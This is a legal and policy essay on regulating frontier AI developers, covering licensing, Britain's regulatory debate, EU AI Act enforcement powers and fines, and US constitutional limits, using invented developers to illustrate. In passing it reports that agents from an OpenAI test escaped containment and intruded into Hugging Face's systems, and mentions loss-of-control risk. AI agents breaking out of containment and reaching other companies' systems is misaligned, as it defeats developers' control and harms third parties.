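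Courts would review decisions to withdraw a private regulator's licence, and would probably hear disputes between regulators and their clients. Injured people could still sue the developer unless legislators added a protection from liability like the one Ball proposes.

### Capture, vague standards, incumbents and delay

Capture means that a regulator serves the industry it oversees instead of the public. The FAA let Boeing's employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. A US House committee concluded in 2020 that Boeing had withheld crucial information and that the arrangement created conflicts of interest. An AI regulator would face similar pressure to rely on the developers' staff, who know the models best and earn far more than officials.

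Banking and nuclear regulators have developed some measures that reduce regulatory capture. They can move supervisors to another company at least every five years, make them wait before taking a job in the industry, and examine the same issue at several companies at once. But regulators also lose expertise this way, since a supervisor who has just learned how a company works may have to leave it.

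Wills concedes that developers may not know how to comply with a supervisor's expectations. Negligence law is also vague, but a court explains its decision in public after hearing both sides. A supervisor's advice, however, comes before the test, when Alder can still change its plans. If the regulator published the advice without naming the company, Cedar could benefit from it too. The Oxford Martin School's *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* adds that a clear statute can help innovation by making the rules predictable.

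Licensing may also protect established companies from new competitors. If an application cost $20 million, it would add 1% to the cost of a $2 billion project but 20% to the cost of a $100 million one. Belfield replies that a compute threshold exempts smaller projects, and that compliance would be a small part of the cost of a frontier training run. Both points are true only as long as the regulator keeps raising the threshold.

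Some established developers want more regulation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in November for legislation on risk assessments, audits and independent evaluators, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards*. Legislators could reduce any advantage such a law gave Anthropic over poorer competitors by charging fees in proportion to each developer's spending, while applying the same safety requirements to equally dangerous models.

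Delay is a more serious problem for AI than for many other products. The FDA aims to review most standard applications for new drugs within ten months of accepting them, by which time a frontier AI model might be out of date. An AI regulator would need a deadline of weeks, and the law would have to specify what happens if the regulator misses it. Automatic approval would reward developers for overwhelming the regulator with documents, while automatic refusal would let the regulator block a model by doing nothing. If a model was useful for defence, a sensible compromise might be a limited release to security companies while the review continued.

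### Britain's debate over a single regulator

British governments have long relied on existing regulators to deal with AI in their own sectors (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, *From Turing to Tomorrow*, 2025). In 2023 the government created what is now the AI Security Institute to study the most serious risks, but did not regulate frontier development. Before winning the 2024 election, Labour promised binding rules for the most powerful developers, but it has not yet introduced a bill. In September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator.

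In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, Oliver Ritchie argues for a regulator of the largest models. The AI Security Institute can warn a company about a danger but cannot make it act or even cooperate with testing. A single regulator could also ask a few developers to make their models harder to misuse, instead of leaving several regulators to ask thousands of businesses that cannot change the models.

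Ritchie's best example is Anthropic's Mythos model. Anthropic restricted access because of the model's hacking ability, and its executives chose which businesses could use it early to improve their defences. The British government had no formal say. Fuller thought polycentric decisions like this one unsuitable for a court, and Ritchie argues that a regulator accountable to Parliament should have made it.

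Developers might tell the institute less if they feared a regulator would use the information against them. Ritchie would keep the two bodies separate and limit what they could share with each other. He thinks voluntary cooperation could decline anyway, because a warning from the institute may become evidence in a negligence claim against the company that received it.

The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He claimed that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. In *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026), the lawyer John Buyers responds that Narayan overstated the position. Developers can train on material they own or have licensed, and copyright owners usually enforce their rights through civil suits.

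Copyright law is a poor substitute for a safety licence because a developer that paid for all its training data could build an extremely dangerous model without infringing copyright. Breese reports that Getty Images dropped its claim over the training of Stability AI's image model because it accepted there was no evidence that the training had happened in Britain.

In October the government proposed a narrower approach in an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reports that the amendment would let ministers inspect AI companies, require them to test their models and penalise those that refused. A developer could come under the law if, for example, an energy company relied on its model. Smith objects that the clause would give the government very broad discretion and that Parliament had little time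 to examine it.

She also warns that Britain could lose access to the best models. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. But Britain had no frontier AI licence, so the 7% does not measure the delay a licence would cause.

In its reply to the human rights committee on 20 November, the government emphasised the role of existing regulators. Ten days later the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that he wanted agreement on international principles before further national legislation, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). He hopes the G20 group of major economies will agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety in November 2027. He acknowledged that governments might have to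 act sooner, and that the cyber bill does not fully address the wider problems of AI.

In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Burnham calls for human control of AI, openness about risks and incidents, checks by independent experts, and AI that benefits the public. He also warns that AI may soon be able to improve itself with little or no human involvement. If so, independent experts will need access to research inside the companies, but the AI Security Institute cannot currently compel developers to admit them.

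Britain has some reason to wait for an international agreement, because most frontier developers are based elsewhere. A British regulator could control which models companies offer in Britain and inspect Google DeepMind's work in London, but it would have little power over a test in San Francisco. Ritchie accepts that banning a model in Britain would not keep out a virus that someone abroad had designed with it, but a ban could protect British children from a chatbot that starts sexual conversations. Ritchie also expects a regulator to strengthen Britain's position in international negotiations. Even if those negotiations succeed, each country will need a body with the power to inspect developers within its borders.

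## How the European Union enforces its AI Act against model developers

The European Commission, the EU's executive, can already inspect frontier AI developers, fine them and take their models off the European market. Under the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, developers don't need a licence to release a model, but they have to meet a set of duties. If they fail to, the Commission can act against them through its AI Office. Its enforcement powers over model developers began on 2 August 2026, less than three weeks after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in.

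### Which models the Act covers

The AI Act's duties apply to any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever the company is based. A general-purpose model is one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The company must document the model, inform businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

Developers have more duties if their model carries "systemic risk". The Act presumes this when training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. The European Commission can also designate other models, for example because of their capabilities or number of users. The developer must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from hackers. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the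 microscope* (2026) lists biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control among the risks the Commission has in mind.

Alder, Birch and Cedar, the three invented developers, would all owe these duties. Each used more than 10^25 operations in training, and the EU has no revenue threshold that would exempt Birch. A model that only forecast the weather would not be general-purpose, so the duties would not apply to it, however much compute it took to train.

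The Act is weaker on testing. Under the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act does not cover research, testing or development before a model reaches the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. This exclusion could cover OpenAI's July test, at least for the model OpenAI had not yet released. The Commission might argue that the test took place in real-world conditions because it reached another company's live systems, but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory, and OpenAI had meant to keep its agents contained.

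The Commission's executive vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, takes a broader view. She said in October that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The Act partly supports this view, because the duty to reduce systemic risks extends to risks from a model's development (text published by Mishcon de Reya). A court could reconcile the two provisions by holding a developer responsible for how it built a model it sells in Europe, but not for experiments on a model that never reaches Europe.

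PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* reports that the Commission cannot use its full powers over models already on the market before 2 August 2025 until August 2027, a year later than for newer models. OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after the cut-off, so the extra year does not apply to it.

### From an information request to a recall

Only the Commission can enforce these duties (*Article 88*, reproduced by activeMind.legal). National authorities supervise most other AI systems and can ask the Commission to act against a model developer. The Commission's main powers, set out in its online text of the Act, cover information requests (*Article 91*), evaluations (*Article 92*), corrective measures (*Article 93*) and fines (*Article 101*).

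The Commission may begin a case with private technical discussions with the developer, which it calls its "first tool of choice" in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. If these fail, it can formally request documents or information, and the developer must reply. The Commission states the legal basis, purpose, deadline and possible fines in the request.

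If the reply is not enough to judge whether the developer has complied, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. It can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, in particular after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. Either way, it must first consult the European AI Board, which represents the member states.

In July 2026, the Commission set out how evaluations work in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*. The Commission could require Alder to hand over source code and model weights, give evaluators the same access as its own employees, and switch off any logging that would show what the evaluators were testing. California's attorney general has no comparable power. Outside experts may carry out the evaluations, but the Commission must consider whether they have had contracts with any developer in the previous 12 months.

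After an evaluation that raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can tell the developer to reduce the risk. It can also tell the developer to restrict sales of the model, withdraw it or recall it. These are "requests" under Article 93, but a developer that refuses one risks a fine. If the developer offers to fix the problem during discussions, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. The developer then faces legal consequences if it breaks the commitment, unlike a developer that misses a deadline under the White House Accord.

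Article 93 lets the Commission require compliance with the basic duties for all general-purpose models but, oddly, does not mention the article containing the extra duties for systemic-risk models. The Commission could fine Alder for guarding its weights badly, but would apparently need an evaluation that raised concerns before it could order better security. A recall is a much harsher measure, yet it requires only that the Commission consider it "necessary and appropriate". The EU's general principle of proportionality would still rule out a recall where a milder step would be enough.

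Under the July regulation, the Commission can temporarily keep a model off the market before opening a case for a fine, if it finds an apparent infringement and an urgent risk of serious damage. A developer might challenge the power itself, because the legislators asked the Commission to write rules on evaluations and on the procedure for fines, and a temporary ban arguably falls under neither.

### How large a fine could be

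The Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, withholds or falsifies information, ignores a corrective measure or refuses access to a model. The maximum is 3% of the company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For an invented company with a turnover of €50 billion, it would be:

€50 billion × 3% = €1.5 billion

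That is more than a thousand times the maximum penalty for one violation of California's frontier AI law. The EU penalty also applies to a company that refuses to answer questions, so refusing does not necessarily cost less than admitting a breach.

The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with less than €500 million in annual turnover. A developer with a turnover of €40 million could in theory be fined more than a third of a year's revenue. Elsewhere in the Act, small companies face whichever maximum is lower, but Article 101 has no such rule. The Commission must still keep the fine proportionate to the nature, gravity and duration of the breach.

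Before fining a developer, the Commission has to send it preliminary findings. The developer gets at least 21 days to reply in up to 50 pages, not counting annexes of evidence. It can see the documents the findings mention, with other people's business secrets redacted, while its outside lawyers and experts can normally read the whole file unredacted. The Commission has five years from the breach to impose a fine. Each new step in the investigation restarts this period, up to a limit of ten years plus any time the case spends in court.

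The developer can then challenge the Commission's decision in the EU's General Court and appeal from there to the Court of Justice on points of law. The judges have "unlimited jurisdiction" over fines, which means they can lower or raise a fine themselves. If the Commission fined the invented company €900 million for two years of negligence and the court found only one, the judges could set a new fine of, say, €400 million.

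### The code of practice and the guidelines

The Act requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risk but gives little detail on how. Independent experts supplied much of it in a code of practice, published in July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed, while Meta refused.

A developer can rely on the code of practice to show that it has complied with the Act, but the code does not bind a court. Judges could find that a developer broke the law while following the code, or that a developer who never signed it complied by other means. Signing still has an advantage, because the Commission must consider commitments made under the code when it sets a fine.

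The Commission's guidelines, also from July 2025, interpret the Act. For example, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on the duties of a developer if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The Act contains no such fraction, and the EU courts could choose another. But the guidelines restrict the Commission. In *Dansk Rørindustri* (2005), a competition case, the Court of Justice held that the Commission may breach the principle of equal treatment if it departs from rules it has published about its own conduct. Alder could therefore object if the Commission applied a stricter fraction to it than to Cedar.

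### Reporting a serious incident

The guidance on incident reporting goes beyond the law. The Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". It defines a serious incident as a malfunction or other incident involving an AI system that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment.

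The code turns the Act's requirement to report serious incidents without "undue delay" into fixed deadlines, which run from when the developer learns that its model was involved. A developer normally has two days to report the disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The Act's own list of serious incidents does not include cybersecurity breaches.

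Suppose thieves copy Alder's model weights but have not yet used them. Under the code, Alder has five days to report the theft. Under the Act, it could argue that no AI system had malfunctioned and that none of the listed harms had happened. The Commission could answer that legislators were unlikely to have made model developers report incidents if only finished systems counted. EU judges often interpret laws by their purpose, so they might accept this answer to the first objection, but adding theft to the list of harms would be a stretch. If Alder had not signed the code, the Commission would do better to accuse it of poor cybersecurity than of failing to report.

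The break-in at Hugging Face raises the same difficulty. The code covers cyberattacks. If it applied to the test, the five-day period would have ended by 26 July, because OpenAI acknowledged on 21 July that the agents were its own. To prove a breach of the Act itself, the Commission would have to show, for instance, that the intrusion seriously harmed property.

According to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models*, the Commission has published a form for these reports. A form makes reports more consistent but cannot widen the definition of a serious incident. Legislators could widen it by adding model theft and loss of control to the Act.

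### What customers, individuals and national courts can do

A business that builds its product on someone else's model can complain to the Commission that the developer has broken the rules. *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), a Commission notice, requires complaints to give reasons and does not allow them to be anonymous. If a complaint leads to proceedings that could result in a fine, the business can comment before the Commission drops them. A company attacked by an escaped agent does not have this right unless it also builds on the developer's model. Employees can report suspected breaches anonymously through a separate whistleblower tool.

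Individuals have fewer powers to enforce the Act. They can complain to a national authority about a breach and ask for an explanation of certain decisions made with high-risk AI systems, as Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* summarises. Neither right lets them sue a model developer for damages. To do that, they must rely on product liability or national negligence law, though a breach of the Act may help prove their case.

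Consumer organisations may also be able to enforce the Act against model developers. The legislators added it to the list of EU laws that approved organisations can enforce through collective actions in national courts, where they can seek injunctions and compensation for consumers. A developer would argue that only the Commission may enforce the rules on general-purpose models. The organisation could respond that the Commission's exclusive power covers official supervision and fines, not civil claims. If the developer won, consumers would depend on the Commission to act.

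### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in Europe, dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August.

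Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One, sent to developers of some of the most advanced models, covered safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of released models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or taken part in the informal discussions. Arab48 instead reports that the Commission was reviewing answers about safety and security from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese. Mondaq's account is more detailed, and the figure of more than 30 probably reflects missing paperwork more than dangerous models.

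Mätzler reports that the AI Office headed its letters to developers "Simple request for information". Under the Act's separate rules for some AI systems, a company need not answer a simple request. Article 91 makes no such exception for model developers, and Article 101 provides for fines if they don't comply. A developer that ignored its letter might argue that the heading misled it, but the Act's wording favours the Commission.

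The Commission then took a harder line in public. Asked about OpenAI's escaped agents on 11 September, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was high time for developers to "get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). The Commission is also building secure environments where it can test advanced models itself (etailment, *EU-Kommission*, 2026).

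By early December 2026, there were no reports of the Commission fining a model developer, ordering a corrective measure or restricting a model under the Act. Four months is a short time for such an investigation. The information requests show that the Commission is willing to use its power to ask questions, but they are not findings that anyone broke the law.

### One body that writes guidance, investigates and fines

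The Act does fairly well on equality before the law. It covers every company that offers a sufficiently powerful general-purpose model in Europe, whether or not the company is based there, and leaves them all liable under ordinary law. The extra duties depend on what the model can do, or at least on a rough proxy for it. The later deadline for older models is harder to justify by risk, since going on sale in July 2025 does not make a model safer. But it gave companies time to adapt models they had released under different rules.

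The Act's record on generality is more mixed. The Commission can change the compute threshold, but the European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, can block the change within three months, or six if they extend the period. This is a reasonable check against moving the threshold to catch one company. The Commission's power to designate a single model is closer to an order aimed at a known developer. Raz would accept it because the Commission acts under criteria announced in advance, but those criteria are loose enough to leave it a good deal of choice.

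The regime is most open to criticism for the discretion it gives the Commission, which interprets the rules in guidelines, decides whom to investigate, gathers the evidence and sets the fine. The Commission's leaders also negotiate trade with the United States, where most of the companies concerned are based, and might be tempted to punish or spare a company for reasons unrelated to AI. A judge who had told a defendant to correct its conduct before seeing its evidence would probably have to leave the case, but the Commission will decide any case that follows from its August questions. Because the discussions are private, outsiders also cannot check whether Alder and Cedar received the same advice.

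Defenders of the arrangement can point out that the developer has a right to see the evidence and answer it and, more importantly, that courts can review the Commission's decisions. In *Menarini v. Italy* (2011), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that a competition authority could impose a punitive fine because independent judges had been able to review the decision fully. The AI Act gives judges at least as much power over the Commission's fines. Combining the roles is also practical, since officials who have spent months studying a model are better placed to judge its developer's excuses.

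Court review protects developers better against fines than against recalls. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169* confirms that the EU courts can review every decision the Commission makes under the Act, but their unlimited jurisdiction covers only penalties. They can annul an unlawful recall but cannot replace it with a milder measure, and they usually defer to the Commission on complex technical questions unless it has made an obvious error. An appeal also does not suspend the recall. The developer would have to ask for a suspension and prove that waiting would cause serious and irreparable harm, and EU judges rarely accept lost sales as irreparable unless they threaten the company's survival. A company with €50 billion in turnover would struggle to show such a threat, even if its model was out of date by the time it won the appeal.

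## Constitutional limits on special regimes and on orders aimed at one company

The US Constitution would keep Congress from giving an American regulator all the powers of the EU's AI Office. A jury may have to decide the facts before a developer pays a fine, the president can dismiss the officials in charge, and judges interpret the regulator's statute for themselves. A regulator that decides which models a company may release also has to respect freedom of speech.

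### Juries and agency fines

The Seventh Amendment preserves the right to a jury in federal civil suits of the kind that common law courts traditionally heard. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the sale of investments, had fined a hedge fund manager $300,000 for fraud after a hearing before its own judge. The Supreme Court held 6–3 that he had a right to a jury, because the penalty was meant to punish him and the charge closely resembled a common law fraud claim.

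The Court did not overrule *Atlas Roofing* (1977), which let an agency fine employers without a jury for breaking new workplace safety rules that had no counterpart in the common law. An AI regulator could argue that a duty to report incidents within 72 hours is just as new. It would have a weaker argument for fining the fictional developer Alder without a jury over a false safety claim, since that is close to fraud.

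The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *FCC v. AT&T, Inc.* (2026) offers a more promising model for an AI regulator. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had assessed penalties of about $57 million against AT&T and $47 million against Verizon for failing to protect customers' location data. The companies paid and then argued that the FCC had denied them a jury trial. On 4 June the Court ruled against them 8 to 1, because an FCC penalty does not bind anyone until the government has won a jury trial.

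Suppose Congress gave an AI regulator the same procedure, and the regulator believed that Alder had hidden an incident. It would send Alder a notice of the charge, read Alder's written reply and then issue an order for, say, $50 million. Alder could ask an appeals court to review the order on the regulator's record, without a jury. If Alder did nothing instead, the Justice Department would have five years to sue, and a jury would decide the facts afresh. In the meantime Alder would owe no interest, and the regulator could not hold the unpaid order against it in other proceedings.

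The regulator could therefore investigate, publish its conclusions and name a penalty amount on its own, but it could not force a company to pay. The Court did not think the reputational damage from such an order was enough to require a jury. Justice Clarence Thomas dissented, arguing that the government must go through a court whenever it wants to take someone's property (TV Technology, *Supreme Court Upholds FCC’s Authority to Levy Fines*).

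Most existing agencies cannot rely much on the decision. A&O Shearman's *Supreme Court Upholds FCC’s Power To Fine Regulated Parties Without Jury Trial* (2026) describes the FCC's process as somewhat unusual. The SEC, by contrast, could collect its penalties directly, for example by taking part of a person's wages. The FCC process gives a rich company little reason to pay quickly, and a developer could release many new models before the five years ran out.

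The Seventh Amendment right to a jury mainly concerns money, so it would not normally stop a regulator from ordering a developer to suspend a dangerous test. The amendment also does not bind the states, so New York's new AI office can impose its $1,000-a-day fine after its own hearing unless state law gives the developer a right to a jury. The California Supreme Court held in *Nationwide Biweekly* (2020) that defendants have no right to a jury when the state seeks penalties under the Unfair Competition Law, so a judge alone can decide the penalties California wants from OpenAI.

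### The president's power to dismiss regulators

Congress has often tried to shield regulators from politics by letting the president dismiss them only for good cause. The Supreme Court approved this arrangement for the FTC in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935). When President Trump dismissed FTC commissioner Rebecca Slaughter, the FTC Act allowed removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance (National Constitution Center, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*). On 29 June 2026 the Court ruled 6–3 for Trump in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled *Humphrey's Executor* (Venable, *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor and Permits At-Will Removal of FTC Commissioners* (2026)).

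According to a passage of the majority opinion quoted in National Law Review, Congress may still protect the members of an agency from dismissal if the agency exercises no executive power. An advisory panel on AI risk might qualify. A body that inspects developers, grants licences or brings cases would exercise executive power, so the president could dismiss its leaders over a single decision.

Wills models his proposed AI supervisors on the Federal Reserve. In the companion case, the Court did not let Trump dismiss a member of the Federal Reserve's board. An AI supervisor probably could not claim the same protection, because the Court had described the Federal Reserve in an earlier order, *Trump v. Wilcox* (2025), as uniquely structured, with a history going back to the first national banks.

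Supporters of the ruling can say that it makes regulators accountable, since voters can blame the president for what regulators do. This is a good argument about broad policy, such as how much risk from AI the country should accept, but it is less convincing about individual cases. An official who can lose her job for refusing to investigate one developer, or for investigating another, is not impartial in the sense the Franks committee intended.

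Congress can reduce this risk without limiting the president's power to dismiss regulators. It can write the licensing criteria into the statute, require published reasons and give developers a quick appeal. It can also let state attorneys general enforce the same duties, because the president cannot dismiss them.

### Interpretation and delegation

For forty years, under the *Chevron* doctrine, federal judges accepted an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if it was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended this practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now interpret statutes themselves, though they may consider the agency's view.

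Suppose Congress required a licence for any model "capable of causing catastrophic harm", and the regulator decided that this covered Cedar's efficient model. Under *Chevron*, Cedar would probably have lost if the regulator's reading was reasonable. Since *Loper Bright*, Cedar wins if it persuades the judge that its own reading is better. But *Loper Bright* still allows Congress to delegate such choices. If Congress had instead told the regulator to define the covered models by rule, the judge would check whether the regulator had stayed within its authority and reasoned sensibly.

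Judges still defer to agencies on many technical facts. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), a case about the environmental review of a railway, the Supreme Court told judges to give agencies substantial deference on such matters. An AI regulator would therefore have more freedom to interpret the results of a hacking test than to interpret its own statute.

Congress may not give away its power to make laws, so a statute that lets a regulator write rules for AI must contain an "intelligible principle" to guide it. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court held by 6 votes to 3 that the law behind the FCC's programme for extending phone and internet access met this test, because Congress had specified whom the programme should help and what kinds of service it should pay for. A law directing a regulator to set a threshold that captures models able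 to carry out large cyberattacks, and to revise it as training methods improve, should easily pass.

*Consumers' Research* also matters for private oversight bodies like those Ball and Hadfield propose. The FCC relied on a private company to estimate how much money the programme needed, and the Court accepted this because the company only advised the FCC, which made the decisions. An appeals court was stricter in *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), holding that FINRA probably could not expel a securities dealer before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. If a private regulator could shut down an AI developer, Congress would be wise to let a government agency review the decision before it took effect.

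A regulator cannot stretch an old statute to make up for the lack of a new one. The major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court applied in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), requires clear authority from Congress for decisions of vast economic and political significance. Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that Congress would have to pass a new law before an agency could require approval for AI models. They also worry that the rulemaking procedure is too slow for AI, so Congress might have to shorten it.

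### Licences and freedom of speech

A prior restraint is a government ban on expression before it takes place, and American courts are more suspicious of it than of punishment afterwards. Mark and Scher ask whether requiring a licence to release a model would be a prior restraint. They think the algorithms used to build a model are probably speech, because engineers write, read and discuss them. They doubt that a model's weights are speech, because nobody discusses trillions of numbers one by one and the numbers are instructions to a machine.

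The best-known case is *Bernstein v. Department of State*. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, challenged a rule that required him to get a licence to publish an encryption program. In 1999 a federal appeals court agreed that the rule restrained his speech in source code, the form of a program that people read. It did not extend this finding to object code, which computers run. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, so the opinion is not binding.

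Mark and Scher compare a model to a skyscraper, which has expressive architecture but also lift shafts and fire exits that no one would call speech. They acknowledge the objection that a language model's function is to produce language, which makes its function and expression much harder to separate. People who write with a model also have their own rights, as do their readers. The First Amendment scholar Eugene Volokh notes that the Supreme Court has protected even foreign propaganda because Americans have a right to receive it.

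Other lawyers reject this view, including Peter Salib, who has argued that an AI model's output is not protected speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the Florida suit over a teenager's death, the judge said in 2025 that she was not prepared to treat the chatbot's output as speech at that stage. The Supreme Court has not decided the question.

If the First Amendment does apply, a licence might still be lawful. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censors to decide promptly, bear the burden of justifying a refusal, and allow quick access to a judge. Other cases require clear standards, so that an official cannot refuse a licence because she dislikes the applicant's opinions. Mark and Scher think an approval system could include all these safeguards.

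Most of the licensing proposals would run into trouble over the burden of proof. They would have the developer show that its model is safe, whereas *Freedman* would make the regulator show that it is dangerous. If the evidence on a new model is inconclusive, the developer would lose under the proposals but win under *Freedman*. A rule that treats a missed deadline as a refusal would also be hard to defend under *Freedman*.

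The regulator could avoid this by showing that the licence does not depend on what the model expresses. Courts call such rules content-neutral, and the rules must serve an important public interest but do not need all of the *Freedman* safeguards. Requiring Alder to test its agents on isolated computers is clearly content-neutral. If the licence also required its model to refuse to explain how to make a virus more contagious, that condition would regulate content, and courts would uphold it only if it was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

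Mark and Scher think that stricter test is hard but not impossible to meet. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let the government forbid Americans to teach designated terrorist groups even peaceful ways to resolve disputes, without proof that either group in the case was about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher expect courts to accept the danger of biological weapons more readily than the danger of losing control of AI.

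Critics of licensing can answer that safety tests consist largely of reading what a model writes, and that training a model to avoid certain answers can unintentionally change others. A licence could therefore affect lawful speech about politics or science. This is a good reason to prefer conditions on containment and security, and to be specific about any forbidden content. The objection is weaker against licensing the training of a model that the company has not offered to anyone.

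Classifying AI research as secret would be harder to justify. In 1971, the Supreme Court refused to let the government stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Mark and Scher take the case to mean that the government can block publication only if it would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. A federal judge did stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from publishing an article on hydrogen bomb design in 1979, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information. A researcher with a more efficient way to train models would argue that her article, unlike the one on the bomb, describes a method with many harmless uses.

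Milder rules can also raise First Amendment questions. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), an appeals court found that California probably could not make social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. The state AI laws are easier to defend because they require disclosures about tests and physical dangers more than about controversial opinions. A requirement to report on a model's political bias would be closer to the social media case.

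### Laws that name a company

The Constitution forbids Congress and the states to pass bills of attainder. A law that names a company is a bill of attainder only if it also punishes the company without a trial. To decide whether a law punishes, courts ask whether the burden resembles historical punishments such as confiscation or exclusion from an occupation, whether it reasonably serves a purpose other than punishment, and whether legislators meant to punish.

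In *United States v. Lovett* (1946), the Supreme Court struck down a law that cut off the salaries of three named officials whom a congressional committee considered subversive. Technology companies have had less success challenging laws that name them. In 2017, Congress banned federal agencies from using products made by Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company. An appeals court upheld the ban the following year because it protected government computers from a plausible threat. Congress then barred agencies from buying equipment made by Huawei, a Chinese manufacturer, and from dealing with many contractors that used such equipment. A federal court in Texas upheld that law in 2020, treating it mainly as a condition on how the government spent its own money.

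The TikTok law went further because it affected the company's business with the public. In 2024 Congress ordered TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell the American service or see it shut down. A federal appeals court rejected the attainder claim, partly because a sale would let TikTok keep operating. The Supreme Court upheld the law unanimously in January 2025, but considered only the free-speech challenge. It accepted that TikTok's foreign ownership and the amount of data it held on Americans justified singling it out. Trump repeatedly postponed enforcement, and in January 2026 TikTok announced a joint venture with mostly non-Chinese owners.

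These cases suggest that a law forbidding federal agencies to buy Alder's models would survive. A law that forbade Alder by name to train any model would come much closer to excluding it from an occupation. Legislators could improve that law's chances by letting Alder resume training once an outside examiner confirmed that it had fixed its containment. But a court might still ask why Congress had not applied the same condition to every developer, since an American developer's competitors may have poor security too.

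The ban on bills of attainder applies to legislatures, so a company targeted by an order from the president or a department has to rely on the limits of the statute behind the order, freedom of speech and the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process.

### Federal measures against Anthropic

In 2026 the Trump administration took two kinds of action against Anthropic, first as a supplier to the armed forces and later as the developer of a model that officials considered dangerous.

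| Measure | Legal basis | Notice to Anthropic | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply chain designation, announced 27 February | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, on defence purchasing | An ultimatum three days earlier | A California federal court held it unlawful on 27 August |
| Second supply chain designation, 3 March | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, on federal purchasing | A formal notice on 4 March | An appeals court in Washington upheld it on 25 September; Anthropic has challenged the ruling |
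| Export licence requirement for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12 June | Export control law | A letter imposing the requirement | The government withdrew it on 30 June; no reported court ruling |

The supply dispute began over a contract in which the Department of War, as the administration calls the Department of Defense, wanted Anthropic's Claude models to be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but would not allow lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. At a meeting on 24 February, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply the model without restrictions.

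Anthropic refused. On the 27th Trump posted online that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that defence contractors could not do any business with it. The Yale Journal on Regulation notes that the department could have ended the relationship through ordinary purchasing procedures.

In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that these measures were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. Judge Rita Lin found that the government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum that officials wrote after two of the three actions she was reviewing. The government had dropped its argument that Anthropic could access its models through a back door once the military had installed them. It also conceded that the company's technology was no riskier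 than any other opaque AI model.

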